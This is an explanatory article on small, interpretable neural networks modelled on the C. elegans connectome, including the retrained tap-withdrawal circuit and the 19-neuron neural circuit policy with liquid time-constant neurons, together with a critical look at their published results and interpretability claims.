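# Small interpretable neural networks built on mapped nervous systems

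## The worm's nervous system as a network, and what it means to interpret one

Artificial neural networks are computer programs in which simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the program does its task. The largest networks have many billions of weights, and nobody can say what most of the individual weights or units contribute. Some researchers therefore build networks with only a dozen or a few hundred units and copy the pattern of connections, exactly or loosely, from an animal whose nervous system biologists have mapped cell by cell. They hope such a network can park a robot or steer a car while people can still say what each unit does.

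A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Most of the small networks derive from the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a transparent soil worm about a millimetre long.

### The map and its revisions

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist in Cambridge, England, picked the worm in the 1960s because he wanted an animal whose nervous system a laboratory could describe completely. The fruit fly, with about 100,000 neurons, seemed too complex. Emmons (2015) recounts the work in *The beginning of connectomics*. Nichol Thomson cut worms into extremely thin slices. A room-sized computer with 64 kilobytes of memory proved too weak to trace the nerve fibres, so John White and Eileen Southgate followed each fibre from one electron-microscope print to the next with fine coloured pens. The project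 took 15 years from White's arrival in 1969.

White, Southgate and colleagues (1986) published the first map of an animal's entire nervous system in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*. They counted 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite, a female that also makes its own sperm. The number does not vary between animals, and each cell is distinctive enough to have a name, such as AVA or PVC. They sorted the neurons into 118 classes and found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 600 electrical ones and 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles. The map joins slices from several animals, including a male that supplied a stretch of the body that none of the hermaphrodite series covered.

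In *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2009) added or updated more than 3,000 contacts in the earlier map, many of them on motor neurons along the belly. They counted 6,393 chemical synapses, 890 electrical synapses and 1,410 junctions with muscle, but estimated that their map was still only about 90% complete. Cook and colleagues published maps of both sexes in 2019, and Witvliet and colleagues reconstructed eight genetically identical worms from birth to adulthood in 2021, a sequence that *DevoTG* (2026) sets out.

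*Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual round figure of approximately 8,000 synapses. This figure is loose because the total depends on the map and on whether one counts contacts with muscle. Far fewer pairs of neurons are connected, because two neurons often touch at several points. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, which uses the map by Varshney and colleagues, gives 2,194 distinct one-way chemical connections among 279 neurons. (The worm's other 23 neurons sit in the throat or make no synapses with other neurons.) Those 279 neurons could form 77,562 one-way connections, of which fewer than 3% exist.

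### Two kinds of synapse, and the route from touch to movement

At a chemical synapse, the sending neuron releases a transmitter that makes the receiving neuron more active (excitatory) or less active (inhibitory). Signals cross in one direction only. At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, the two cell membranes lie about 8 nanometres apart, and channels let current pass directly between the cells. The current flows from the higher voltage to the lower, in proportion to the difference, so it brings the two voltages closer together.

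Models of the worm treat chemical synapses as more complicated than electrical ones. In Hasani and colleagues' equations, the conductance of a chemical synapse stays near zero while the sending neuron's voltage is low, climbs steeply around a threshold and then levels off. A connection in an ordinary artificial network only multiplies its input by a number. Hasani and colleagues argue that the extra nonlinearity in each synapse lets fewer neurons produce complex behaviour.

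Textbook drawings of the worm arrange its neurons in layers. Sensory neurons respond to touch, chemicals or temperature and pass signals to interneurons, which connect neurons to one another. A few of these, the command interneurons, run the length of the ventral nerve cord along the belly and help determine whether the worm crawls forward or backward. Motor neurons then drive the muscles. Varshney and colleagues report that the path from sensory to motor neuron is typically two or three synapses long. Emmons (2024) calculates in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the command interneurons supply 62% of the chemical input and 55% of the electrical input to the motor neurons of the ventral cord.

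The layers are a fair summary of the main direction in which signals travel, but a builder who adopts them has already simplified the worm considerably. Hasani and colleagues describe sensory and command neurons as mostly feeding forward, with dense loops among the interneurons. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) makes the stronger claim that the worm's neurons do not process information in a feed-forward manner at all. Emmons finds that most interneurons send to about as many cell classes as they receive from, so they spread information as much as they gather it, and that almost every neuron has more than one job. Varshney and colleagues doubt that a three-layer picture is very useful for the electrical synapses alone.

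### What a wiring diagram leaves out

The map gives the number of contacts between two neurons, but not how strongly one affects the other. Varshney and colleagues weight every contact equally, whatever its size. Emmons weights each by the number of slices it spans. Both weights are proxies for the strength of a connection, and Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) point out in *Connectomes* that synapse counts do not translate directly into functional weights.

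Electron micrographs of the worm don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, so modellers guess the sign from the sending neuron's transmitter. They commonly assume, for instance, that the worm's 26 GABA-releasing neurons are inhibitory, although *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* notes that electrical recordings to confirm the signs are still lacking. Published predictions of the signs disagree. A neuron's transmitter can also suggest the wrong sign. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe a temperature-sensing neuron, AFD, that has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY through one transmitter but excites it because AFD also releases a peptide.

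The map also omits the neurons' own dynamics, meaning how quickly a cell responds, how long its activity lasts, and how easily it becomes active. Because the map is static, it doesn't show how synapses change with experience either.

Neurons also signal without synapses, by releasing neuropeptides and monoamines (such as dopamine and serotonin) that drift through the surrounding fluid and change the behaviour of cells some distance away. Biologists call these substances neuromodulators when they adjust how a circuit works. White and colleagues warned in 1986 that their method would miss these signals, which now appear to be extensive. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) reports that, across 281 of the worm's neurons, the average neuron has about 8 partners by synapse and about 79 by diffusing signals. The paper also notes that diffusing signals typically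 do not generate large-scale activity on their own, so the number of partners is a poor guide to their effect. Still, when Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms, the responses differed from what the anatomy predicted, partly because of diffusing signals.

### Three degrees of closeness to biology

Anyone who turns a connectome into a working program has to fill these gaps with measurements, assumptions or training. Programs described as "inspired by the worm" can therefore differ widely in how much of the map they keep.

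The closest approach copies a circuit's neurons, its connections and the type of synapse at each connection. Builders differ in what they add to the copy. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a simulation of the fruit fly's nervous system with nothing fitted. Its makers ran it to see where wiring alone reproduces known biology, and they traced the failures to two things missing from a wiring diagram, an electrical synapse and ongoing activity. Hasani and colleagues copied only the worm's tap-withdrawal circuit, a small group of neurons behind a reflex to touch. They kept its wiring but trained new connection strengths and response speeds so that it could control machines.

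A looser approach uses the connectome as a mask. A matrix *W* holds a weight for every possible connection, and a second matrix *M* holds a 1 where the map shows a synapse and a 0 everywhere else. The network uses the entry-by-entry product of the two as its weights. Training can change any entry of *W*, but connections absent from the map stay at zero. For the worm's chemical synapses, that leaves 2,194 of 77,562 possible weights to learn. The mask doesn't set the sign or strength of a connection, and training may also push a permitted weight to zero, so the finished network can differ considerably from the animal's. Randi and colleagues did something similar when they fitted the strengths and signs of the worm's connections to their recordings and allowed only connections that the map shows.

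The loosest approach is to borrow only the general layout of the worm's nervous system. The builder keeps the sparse wiring and the order of sensory, inter-, command and motor neurons, but chooses the individual connections by some other rule. The 19-neuron driving controller of 2020 is an example, and none of its units corresponds to a particular cell in the worm.

The differences affect both what a network's success can show and how its units can be interpreted. A copied circuit might do well because of its specific wiring or because of its training. Success with a borrowed layout is evidence for the layout at most, and engineers could have arrived at sparse layers without studying a worm. Each unit in a copied circuit is named after a neuron that biologists have studied for decades, but after training has given the unit new parameters and a new task, it may no longer do what the name suggests.

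### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers often call these networks interpretable, and the word covers at least four properties that do not have to occur together.

A network may have few enough parts that someone can print the whole diagram, list every weight and watch every unit while it runs. A full count of the parts includes any trained layers that prepare the input for the small network or turn its activity into actions.

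"Interpretable" can also mean that the activity of single units tracks something we can name, such as pressure on the tail or a bend in the road. The evidence for this is usually a correlation. Randi and colleagues note that correlations do not measure causes directly and reveal relations only among neurons that happen to be active. For example, a unit's activity may closely track the bend in the road even if the unit has no influence on the steering.

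A more demanding standard is that an explanation predicts the effect of interventions, such as which behaviour should disappear when a particular unit is silenced. For example, Martin Chalfie and John Sulston, working in Brenner's group, noticed a set of neurons under the worm's skin with unusually large internal filaments and suspected that they sensed touch. They killed the cells with a laser, and the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. In his history of the map, Emmons explains that the wiring also accounted for the direction of escape, since touch cells in the tail connect to the circuit for crawling forward and those in the head to the circuit for crawling backward.

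Finally, an explanation may be useful to people. An engineer might use it to find a fault, or an inspector might use it to predict when a controller will fail. Only a test with people can establish whether it is useful. A correct explanation can still be too long or too technical to help anyone, and people may like a simple explanation that is wrong.

Small size and known wiring plausibly help with all four. Size alone nearly achieves the first. Known wiring narrows the search for causes, because a unit can act directly only on the units it connects to. Hasani and colleagues go further, claiming that people can interpret their retrained circuit's dynamics cell by cell. An artificial network is also easier to interpret than the worm, because its builder knows the strength, sign and speed of every connection, can easily silence any unit, and does not have to account for peptides that carry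 signals outside the wiring. Gaps in the connectome weaken the claim that such a network works like a worm, but they do not make the network harder to interpret.

A complete list of parts may still not explain what the parts do together. *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind*, a critique of connectomics, argues that knowing a circuit's structure does not reveal its function, since biologists know many cases where one circuit performs different functions and many where different circuits perform the same one. Loops make function even harder to infer, because each unit's activity then depends on the past activity of the others. The touch circuit was unusually easy to study because it has identifiable sensors at one end and muscles at the other. In the worm's head, where most behaviour originates, the same map showed no clear circuits. The neurons there are so heavily cross-connected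 that a few steps lead from almost any one to almost any other.

In 2024, nearly four decades after the first map, Emmons reported that the functions of 26 of the worm's 46 classes of interneuron remained largely unknown, even though the network has only 302 cells. This partly reflects what biologists have studied. They understand how the worm navigates by smell and taste, for which they have had good behavioural tests, much better than how it senses its own body fluid.

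## A worm reflex circuit retrained to control machines, 2018

Tapping the side of a worm's dish makes the worm crawl backward a short distance. The tap shakes the whole animal and stimulates touch cells at both ends, which trigger opposite movements. The neurons that resolve this conflict form the tap-withdrawal circuit. Ardiel, McEwan and Rankin count five sensory neurons and four pairs of interneurons as its main parts. In 2018 researchers in Vienna and their colleagues trained a model of the circuit to balance a pole, drive a car up a hill and park a robot.

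### The reflex and its 1996 simulation

The sensory neurons AVM and ALM respond to touch at the front of the worm, and PLM and PVD respond to touch at the rear. Their signals travel partly through the interneurons AVD and PVC to two command interneurons, AVA and AVB. The worm reverses if AVA becomes the more active of the two and moves forward if AVB does.

In 1995 Stephen Wicks and Catharine Rankin used a laser to kill chosen neurons in the circuit, then tapped the worms' dishes and recorded what the worms did. *Model Checking Tap Withdrawal in C. Elegans* (Islam, DeFrancisco and colleagues, 2015) reports that 98% of the intact worms reversed, while the rest sped up or did not respond.

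Wicks, Roehrig and Rankin (1996), in *A dynamic network simulation of the nematode tap withdrawal circuit*, then modelled the circuit with an equation for each neuron's voltage. They used the worm's behaviour to predict the signs of the connections, which the wiring diagram lacks. The simulated worm's response depends on the difference between AVA's voltage and AVB's, added up over the period after the tap. A large positive total means the worm reverses, a large negative total means it speeds up, and a total near zero means it doesn't respond.

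The wiring alone does not determine which of these happens. Islam and colleagues kept the connections of the 1996 model and varied how easily current passes through the electrical synapses of three sensory neurons. They found that some ranges of values guarantee a reversal, some guarantee acceleration and some guarantee no response. The 2018 work depends on being able to change a reflex circuit's behavior this way, by changing its parameters.

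Biologists may yet revise the account of the reflex as a contest between two commands. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* suggests that reverse motion may act as a brake on forward motion rather than as its opposite. The paper also calls it unclear in advance whether anyone can meaningfully isolate a small circuit from such a densely connected nervous system. An engineer who borrows the circuit can ignore both doubts, as long as nobody treats the controller's success as evidence about the worm.

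### Keeping the wiring and relearning the numbers

Like the worm's reflex circuit, a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart has to choose between two opposite movements. Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017), in *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, noticed this similarity, kept the circuit's wiring and ran a 12-hour search for new parameters. The resulting circuit reached the maximum score of 1,000. However, the cart drifted slowly towards one end of its track because the circuit sensed the pole's angle and speed of rotation but not the cart's position.

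In *Neuronal Circuit Policies*, Lechner, Hasani and Grosu (2018) extended the method to five tasks, and Hasani and colleagues added more analysis the same year. In *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020) give the fullest comparisons with other networks. They call the retrained circuits "ordinary neural circuits", meaning models of biological circuits that have been given new parameters for a different task.

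The retrained circuit has 11 units: the four kinds of sensory neuron, the interneurons AVD, PVC, DVA, AVA and AVB, and two output units, FWD and REV. Each output unit stands for a group of motor neurons. The circuit has 28 of the 121 possible connections, counting a connection from each unit to itself, so 77% are absent. According to *SIM-CE* (2017), an earlier simulation platform from the same group, the worm's circuit contains almost 360 synapses, so each connection in the model replaces about 13 synapses on average.

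Each interneuron *i* follows an equation for its voltage *V*. With slightly simplified symbols, the 2020 version reads:

Cᵢ dVᵢ/dt = Gᵢ(Lᵢ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ eᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ gᵢⱼ(Eᵢⱼ − Vᵢ)

The left side is the neuron's capacitance *C* multiplied by the rate at which its voltage changes. A larger capacitance makes the voltage change more slowly. The first term on the right is a leak that pulls the voltage back to a resting value *L* with strength *G*. The second term adds the current from electrical synapses, whose strength is *e*.

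The third term covers the chemical synapses. Each pulls the receiving neuron towards a voltage *E*, which is 0 millivolts for an excitatory synapse and −90 for an inhibitory one. The sensory and output units work between −70 and −20 millivolts, so a pull towards 0 makes a neuron more active and a pull towards −90 makes it less active. The maximum strength of the synapse is *w*, and *g* is a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open):

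gᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−σᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − μᵢⱼ)))

Vⱼ is the voltage of the sending neuron. The gate is half open when that voltage equals μ, and σ sets how sharply it opens. Open gates also make the receiving neuron respond faster, so it is a liquid time-constant neuron. The same group developed this type further in its driving controller.

Anyone rebuilding the circuit should use the 2020 formula for the gate. A revised version of the 2018 paper prints the receiving neuron's voltage, Vᵢ, in place of the sending neuron's, Vⱼ. This must be a slip, because the sending neuron would then have no influence through a chemical synapse. Hasani and colleagues' earlier version uses the right neuron but has the wrong signs in the exponent. With its stated μ of −40 millivolts, every gate would stay at least 95% open across the working range.

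Training adjusts *C*, *G* and *L* for the neurons, *w* and σ for the chemical synapses, and *e* for the electrical ones. It cannot add a connection or turn an excitatory synapse into an inhibitory one, but it can reduce a connection's strength to zero.

The builders also choose what the sensory neurons respond to, assigning two neurons to each measurement, one for positive values and one for negative. When the pole leans one way, the voltage of PLM rises from −70 towards −20 millivolts in proportion to the angle. AVM responds in the same way when the pole leans the other way, and ALM and PVD encode the position of the cart similarly. The activity of FWD pushes the cart in one direction, and that of REV pushes it in the other. With four sensory neurons, the circuit can take in only two measurements that can be positive or negative, or four that are always positive.

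Hasani and colleagues also proved in 2018 that a network of such neurons can imitate any smoothly changing system for a limited time, to any desired accuracy, if it has enough interneurons. The theorem does not guarantee this for a circuit with five interneurons and fixed wiring.

### Training by adaptive random search

Most artificial networks learn by gradient methods, which calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the score. The retrained circuit learned by trial and error instead. The 2020 version of the algorithm, adaptive random search, works as follows:

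1. Start with some set of parameters and score it.
2. Add random noise to all the parameters and score the result.
3. If the new set is better, keep it and increase the size of the noise. If not, return to the old set and reduce the noise.
4. If many attempts in a row fail, score the current set again, in case its earlier score was a lucky one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the iterations run out.

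The noise thus grows while the search is making progress and shrinks when it stalls, so the search takes large steps at first and finer ones near a good solution. The 2017 and 2018 versions lacked this adjustment. (The published pseudocode keeps the set with the lower score, so its score must be a cost, such as the reward with its sign reversed.)

A controller can do well on a single attempt by luck, for example if the pole starts almost upright. Lechner and colleagues therefore ran 20 attempts for each set of parameters in the simulated tasks, except for parking, where the simulation had no randomness and one attempt was enough. For pole balancing they averaged only the worst ten, reasoning that a good controller should cope with difficult starts. Averaging the worst attempts worked less well for the hill-climbing car, which earns its reward only on reaching the top. Early in training, a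 few lucky successes are the only sign of progress, and this method discards them.

The method is simple but needs many attempts. The pole-balancing circuit went through 25,000 iterations of 20 simulated attempts each, or half a million attempts in total, and the hill-climbing circuit went through a million. In 2018, Lechner and colleagues trained 12 circuits separately for each task. All of them learned to balance the pole and to park, but only 25% learned the standard version of the hill climb.

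### Tasks and scores

In the mountain car task, the engine is too weak to drive straight up the hill, so the controller has to rock the car back and forth to gain speed. The inverted pendulum task, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, runs for 1,000 steps. From 2018 the builders added a bonus of up to 20% for keeping the cart near the centre, so a perfect run should score about 1,200.

HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 measurements and six outputs, far too many for the circuit. In the 2020 work, Hasani and colleagues added one trained linear layer that reduces the measurements to two signals for the sensory neurons, and another that turns the activity of the two output units into six commands.

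For comparison, they trained two standard types of network with the same number of units and the same search algorithm. The first was a multilayer perceptron, which passes signals forward through layers and has no memory. The second was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which keeps an internal memory from one step to the next. They also trained random circuits with as many neurons and connections as the worm's. The scores are means and standard deviations over a nominal ten runs, with the share of successful runs in brackets.

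| Network | Inverted pendulum | Mountain car | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained circuit | 1,168.5 ± 21.7 (90%) | 91.5 ± 6.6 (80%) | 2,587.4 ± 846.8 (72.7%) |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1,177.5 ± 31.8 (100%) | 95.9 ± 1.9 (100%) | 1,271.8 ± 634.4 (0%) |
| LSTM | 629.0 ± 453.1 (40%) | 97.5 ± 1.3 (100%) | 1,588.9 ± 353.8 (10%) |
| Random circuits | 138.1 ± 263.2 (10%) | 54.0 ± 44.6 (50%) | 1,743.0 ± 642.3 (50%) |

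On the two simple tasks, the retrained circuit performed adequately, but the multilayer perceptron scored slightly higher on both and never failed. The circuit clearly beat both standard networks only on HalfCheetah, even though it had fewer trainable parameters (102, against 104 for the perceptron and 169 for the LSTM). But these standard networks were very small and were trained by random search, which people would not normally choose for them. Hasani and colleagues also compared the circuit with perceptrons trained by two gradient methods, but only on the pendulum and the mountain car, where the scores were similar. The HalfCheetah result is therefore evidence that the circuit outperforms tiny networks trained by random search, but not that it outperforms deep learning as people normally use it.

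The parking task used a real robot, a Pioneer rover. The circuit first learned in simulation to follow a fixed route (forward, left, forward, right, forward, stop). Each checkpoint had a deadline, when the circuit lost reward in proportion to its distance from the checkpoint. The researchers then loaded the trained circuit onto the rover. They described its parking as "reasonable" and published a video, but did not report the rover's error in centimetres or how many attempts succeeded. The result shows that the circuit could work outside simulation, but not how reliably.

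### Two scores for the same circuit

The 2020 paper contains a second set of scores for the retrained circuit, from a direct comparison with random circuits. In this set, the retrained circuit scores 866.4 ± 418 on the pendulum, compared with 1,168.5 in the first set, and 2,891.4 ± 1,016 on HalfCheetah, compared with 2,587.4.

The lower pendulum figure probably includes failed runs, while the higher one leaves them out. Hasani and colleagues attribute the large spreads in the direct comparison to unsuccessful attempts, and Lechner and colleagues stated in 2018 that their published scores covered only successful runs. But the two figures cannot describe the same ten runs. The task gives no negative rewards for a fallen pole, so adding one complete failure to nine runs averaging 1,168.5 would lower the mean to about 1,052 at worst, not 866.

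Failed runs cannot explain the difference between the two HalfCheetah scores, because the score that should include them is higher. The 72.7% success rate also matches 8 successes in 11 runs, and 10 runs could not produce it. The two sets of results probably come from different batches of training runs.

The worm circuit's mountain car score is 91.5 ± 6.6 in both comparisons, exactly the figure that Lechner and colleagues published in 2018 for the successful quarter of their circuits. The random circuits' score of 54.0 ± 44.6 has the large spread expected if it includes failures. If the 2020 paper reused the older number, this comparison is between the worm circuit's successful attempts and all the random circuits' attempts.

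### Did the worm's wiring help?

The worm's circuit still did much better than the random ones on the other two tasks. For the pendulum, the fair comparison is 866.4 with 138.1. That gap is more than four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, despite the small sample. The gap on HalfCheetah is about three standard errors.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The random circuits had the same number of neurons and connections as the worm circuit, and no connections into sensory neurons, but their wiring and connection types (excitatory, inhibitory or electrical) were otherwise random. The worm circuit's advantage could therefore come from its separate layers, its dedicated routes to each output, the signs of its connections or the specific neurons they link. Some random circuits may even have lacked a usable route from a sensor to an output. Ten random circuits are also too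 few to show which features the better ones shared. Later researchers used stricter null models to separate such features.

Another experiment in the 2020 paper suggests that the general layout may matter more than the particular connections. Hasani and colleagues treated circuits as networks of pipes, gave the connections random capacities and calculated the maximum flow from the sensory neurons to the outputs. They compared the worm's circuit with 40,000 random networks in four groups of 10,000, each group more like the worm's circuit than the one before. The worm's circuit carried about 15% more than the average network in the least constrained group, but only 1% more than the average in the most constrained group. Networks in the most constrained group had the same four layers as the worm's circuit and the same share of connections between them, with no duplicate connections and no unit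 connected to itself.

Hasani and colleagues present this as evidence that the worm's design is good. It also means that a random network with the same layout does almost as well by this measure, with no connections copied from the worm. Maximum flow also ignores whether a synapse excites or inhibits, which matters a great deal when a controller has to push a cart left or right. Training the most constrained random networks on the control tasks would have been more informative, but the random circuits in the published task scores followed only the rule about sensory neurons.

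The title's "lottery ticket" refers to the hypothesis that a large untrained network contains small subnetworks that, trained alone, can perform as well as the full network. Hasani and colleagues suggest that evolution has already found such a subnetwork in the worm. The comparison with ten loosely matched random circuits is weak evidence for this idea.

### What the neurons did while the rover parked

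In 2020 Hasani and colleagues described the circuit's dynamics as "fully interpretable at the cell-level". Their main example is the parking run. For this task they connected AVA to two output units, one for turning right and one for driving forward, and AVB to two others, one for turning left and one for driving forward. They plotted each neuron's activity along the rover's route. AVA was highly active while the rover turned right, and AVB while it turned left.

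Most of this description follows from choices the builders made before training began. They connected the command neuron AVA to the unit that turns the rover right, so a right turn requires AVA to activate that unit. The activity of interneurons further upstream is more informative because training was less constrained there. In their 2018 circuit, Lechner and colleagues found that AVD's voltage was higher in right turns and lower in left turns, and that PVC and DVA combined sensory signals before those signals reached AVB.

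To go beyond inspection by eye, Hasani and colleagues proposed a rule in 2018 that labels each neuron's contribution to an output, and they used it again in 2020. Take the neuron AVD and the right-turn unit. Plot the activity of one against the other at every time step, and join consecutive points with short lines. A line slopes upward if the two activities rose together or fell together during that step, and downward if one rose while the other fell. The rule converts each slope to an angle between −90 and 90 degrees, collects the angles in a histogram and counts the positive ones, *P*, and the negative ones, *N*. As printed, it then assigns a label:

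- The contribution is positive if *P* is more than half of *N*.
- It is negative if *N* is more than half of *P*.
- Otherwise the neuron contributes in phases, sometimes with the output and sometimes against it.

These conditions cannot be what the researchers meant. If 550 angles are positive and 450 negative, *P* is more than half of *N* and *N* is more than half of *P*, so the neuron's contribution counts as both positive and negative. The third label never applies, because it requires *P* to be at most half of *N* and *N* to be at most half of *P*, which is possible only if both are zero.

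The definition works better if the overlap between the first two conditions is treated as the third case. A contribution is then positive if *P* is at least twice *N*, negative if *N* is at least twice *P*, and phase-switching in between. For example, 700 positive angles and 300 negative ones make a positive contribution, while 550 and 450 make a phase-switching one. Reading "half" as half of all the angles is less plausible, because a neuron would then switch phases only in an exact tie. The researchers probably used something close to the first reading, since they label several neurons as phase-switching. For the right-turn unit, they mark AVM, AVD and AVA as positive, PVD, PLM and PVC as negative, and DVA and AVB as phase-switching.

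Even with the repair, "contribution" is a misleading word for what the rule measures. It detects whether two activities tend to change in the same direction at the same moment. A tiny fluctuation counts as much as a large swing, and the rule may miss an effect that arrives after a delay. In the pendulum analysis, Hasani and colleagues list REV as a negative contributor to FWD, although both are output units and neither sends a signal to the other in the wiring they describe. Their activities move in opposite directions because of the neurons upstream.

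Correlations can still suggest good hypotheses, and these would be easy to test. If AVD controls the phases of the turn, holding its voltage constant should disrupt the turns and leave the straight stretches mostly intact. But the published analysis of the parking run uses only recorded activity.

It is also unclear how far an explanation of one trained circuit applies to others. Hasani and colleagues reported in 2018 that the neurons' response speeds changed little during parking, but in 2020 they reported that those of PVC and AVA changed considerably. Training starts from random changes, so two circuits with identical wiring may solve the same task in different ways.

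The neurons' roles changed between tasks too. In the pendulum circuit, Lechner and colleagues found two competing groups much like those in the worm, with AVM, AVD, AVA and REV in one and PLM, PVC, AVB and FWD in the other. In the mountain car circuit, AVM and AVD worked with AVB and FWD to push the car towards its target. AVM responds to touch at the front of the worm and promotes retreat, so one could not have reliably predicted its role in the mountain car circuit from its biological role.

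Neurons are even harder to interpret in HalfCheetah than in the pendulum task. A rise in PLM's voltage means that the pole is leaning one way in the pendulum task, but in HalfCheetah it reflects a weighted mixture of 17 measurements, which has to be understood before PLM's response can be explained. The two added layers also need at least 46 weights (17 × 2 for the inputs and 2 × 6 for the outputs). If the total of 102 trainable parameters includes them, almost half of the trained parameters lie outside the worm's circuit.

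## A 19-neuron network laid out like the worm steers a car, 2019–2020

The tap-withdrawal circuit that Hasani and colleagues retrained could take in at most four measurements, because it has only four kinds of sensory neuron. Even a small camera image contains thousands of pixels. The worm has no eyes, so it has no circuit for steering by sight that they could copy. In 2019 and 2020 the same researchers and their colleagues began to design their own circuits, first by hand and then by a partly random procedure, keeping only some general features of the worm's wiring.

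### Design operators, 2019

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues described the hand-built circuits in 2019, in *Designing Worm-inspired Neural Networks for Interpretable Robotic Control*. They took connection patterns between two neurons that occur in the worm, combined them with the neuron model of the retrained circuit, and called the results design operators. For two neurons X and Y, the six operators are:

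- **Excitation:** activity in X makes Y more active.
- **Inhibition:** activity in X makes Y less active.
- **Coupling:** an electrical synapse makes X and Y rise and fall together.
- **Sequencing:** X and Y become active one after the other.
- **Selection:** X and Y compete to be active.
- **Conservation:** X and Y keep each other active, which gives the circuit a memory.

An operator's behaviour depends on both its wiring and the strength of its connections. Lechner and colleagues analysed the simplest case of conservation, a single neuron that excites itself. If the connection is strong, the neuron has two stable voltages, around −70 millivolts (inactive) and −20 millivolts (active), and it remembers which it last reached by staying near it. If the connection is weak, only the inactive state is stable, and the neuron loses this memory.

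To build a network, an engineer lists the movements the robot has to make and gives each one a command neuron. The engineer links two movements by sequencing if one follows the other, and by selection if they must not happen together. Each condition that should trigger a movement gets an interneuron, and each measurement gets a sensory neuron that connects only to the interneurons that use it. Each control action gets a motor neuron. Command neurons for movements that require the action excite this motor neuron, and those for movements that oppose the action inhibit it.

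Lechner and colleagues used these rules to make a Pioneer rover park itself. One circuit drives the rover forward until a laser scanner finds a free space, another parks it in six movements, and a third blocks movement when sonar detects an obstacle behind the rover. The parking circuit has 39 neurons and 49 trainable parameters, which a random search adjusted until the rover followed a reference path.

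According to Lechner and colleagues, the design rules ensure that the function of every node in the parking network is known. This is plausible, since a person gave each neuron its job. However, training sets the connection strengths, and the conservation operator shows that these can change what the same wiring does. The researchers did not silence any neurons to check that they still did their assigned jobs after training. The method's transparency also comes more from the planning than from the worm, since an engineer could plan a circuit of labelled parts without any biology.

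The size comparison is weaker than it looks. The smallest standard recurrent network the researchers tried has 943 parameters, about 19 times the hand-built circuit's 49. But they trained the standard networks to reproduce the hand-built circuit's outputs, so that circuit was perfect by definition. They also tried no standard network with anywhere near 49 parameters, so nobody knows how small one could be and still park the rover.

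The researchers also built a controller for a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a gripper. They gave it five command neurons, one for each stage of picking up an object and putting it down, but connected each joint sensor to two interneurons chosen at random. They wired much more of the camera-based driving network at random, because nobody can list in advance which patterns of pixels should trigger a turn.

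### Wiring a neural circuit policy

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues introduced the neural circuit policy (NCP) in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (2020) and used it to steer a car. The paper draws on Hasani's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments* (2020), which gives more detail.

The driving system has two parts. A convolutional network, a standard type of network for processing images, serves as the encoder and reduces each camera image to 32 numbers, or features. These feed 19 neurons: 12 interneurons, 6 command neurons and 1 motor neuron, whose activity sets the steering. The wiring procedure works layer by layer:

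1. Connect each of the 32 features to a set number of interneurons, chosen at random. A virtual coin toss makes each synapse excitatory or inhibitory.
2. If an interneuron has received no synapse, give it as many as the average interneuron has, from randomly chosen features.
3. Repeat both steps between the interneurons and the command neurons.
4. Add a set number of synapses between randomly chosen command neurons. These are the network's only loops.
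5. Connect a set number of randomly chosen command neurons to the motor neuron.

The network takes from the worm the order of its layers, the loops among command neurons, the sparse connections and the equation for a chemical synapse. Its wiring is not the worm's connectome or any part of it. Running the wiring procedure again produces different connections, and Hasani states that the wiring does not come directly from natural circuits.

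The finished network has 253 synapses, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if every feature and every neuron connected to each of the 19 neurons. The layered layout rules out most of the missing connections. The network has about half of the 498 connections that the layout allows.

### A neuron whose speed depends on its input

The 19 neurons follow the same equation as the retrained circuit, but without electrical synapses. For a neuron with one incoming chemical synapse, it reads:

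C dV/dt = G(L − V) + wg(E − V)

As before, *C* is the neuron's capacitance, *G* the strength of its leak and *L* its resting voltage, while *w*, *g* and *E* are the synapse's maximum strength, its gate and the voltage towards which it pulls. Collecting the terms that contain *V* gives:

C dV/dt = (GL + wgE) − (G + wg)V

Dividing both sides by G + wg then gives:

τ dV/dt = V* − V, where τ = C / (G + wg) and V* = (GL + wgE) / (G + wg)

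The voltage always moves towards the target V* at a rate set by the time constant τ. If the gate stays constant, the gap between *V* and V* shrinks by about 63% in each period of length τ. Since *g* appears in both formulas, an input changes both the target and how quickly the neuron approaches it. This is why the neuron is called a liquid time-constant (LTC) neuron.

If a neuron has a capacitance of 1, a leak conductance of 0.5 and one synapse with a maximum conductance of 1.5, its time constant τ is 1 / 0.5 = 2 when the synapse's gate is closed. When the gate is fully open, τ is 1 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 0.5, so the neuron responds four times as fast.

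| Gate | Time constant τ | Target if the synapse is excitatory (E = 0) | Target if it is inhibitory (E = −90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed (0) | 2 | −70 | −70 |
| Half open (0.5) | 0.8 | −28 | −82 |
| Fully open (1) | 0.5 | −17.5 | −85 |

An inhibitory synapse speeds the neuron up exactly as much as an excitatory one, because *E* does not appear in the formula for τ. The time constant therefore shows how strongly the inputs act on a neuron, but not whether they excite or inhibit it.

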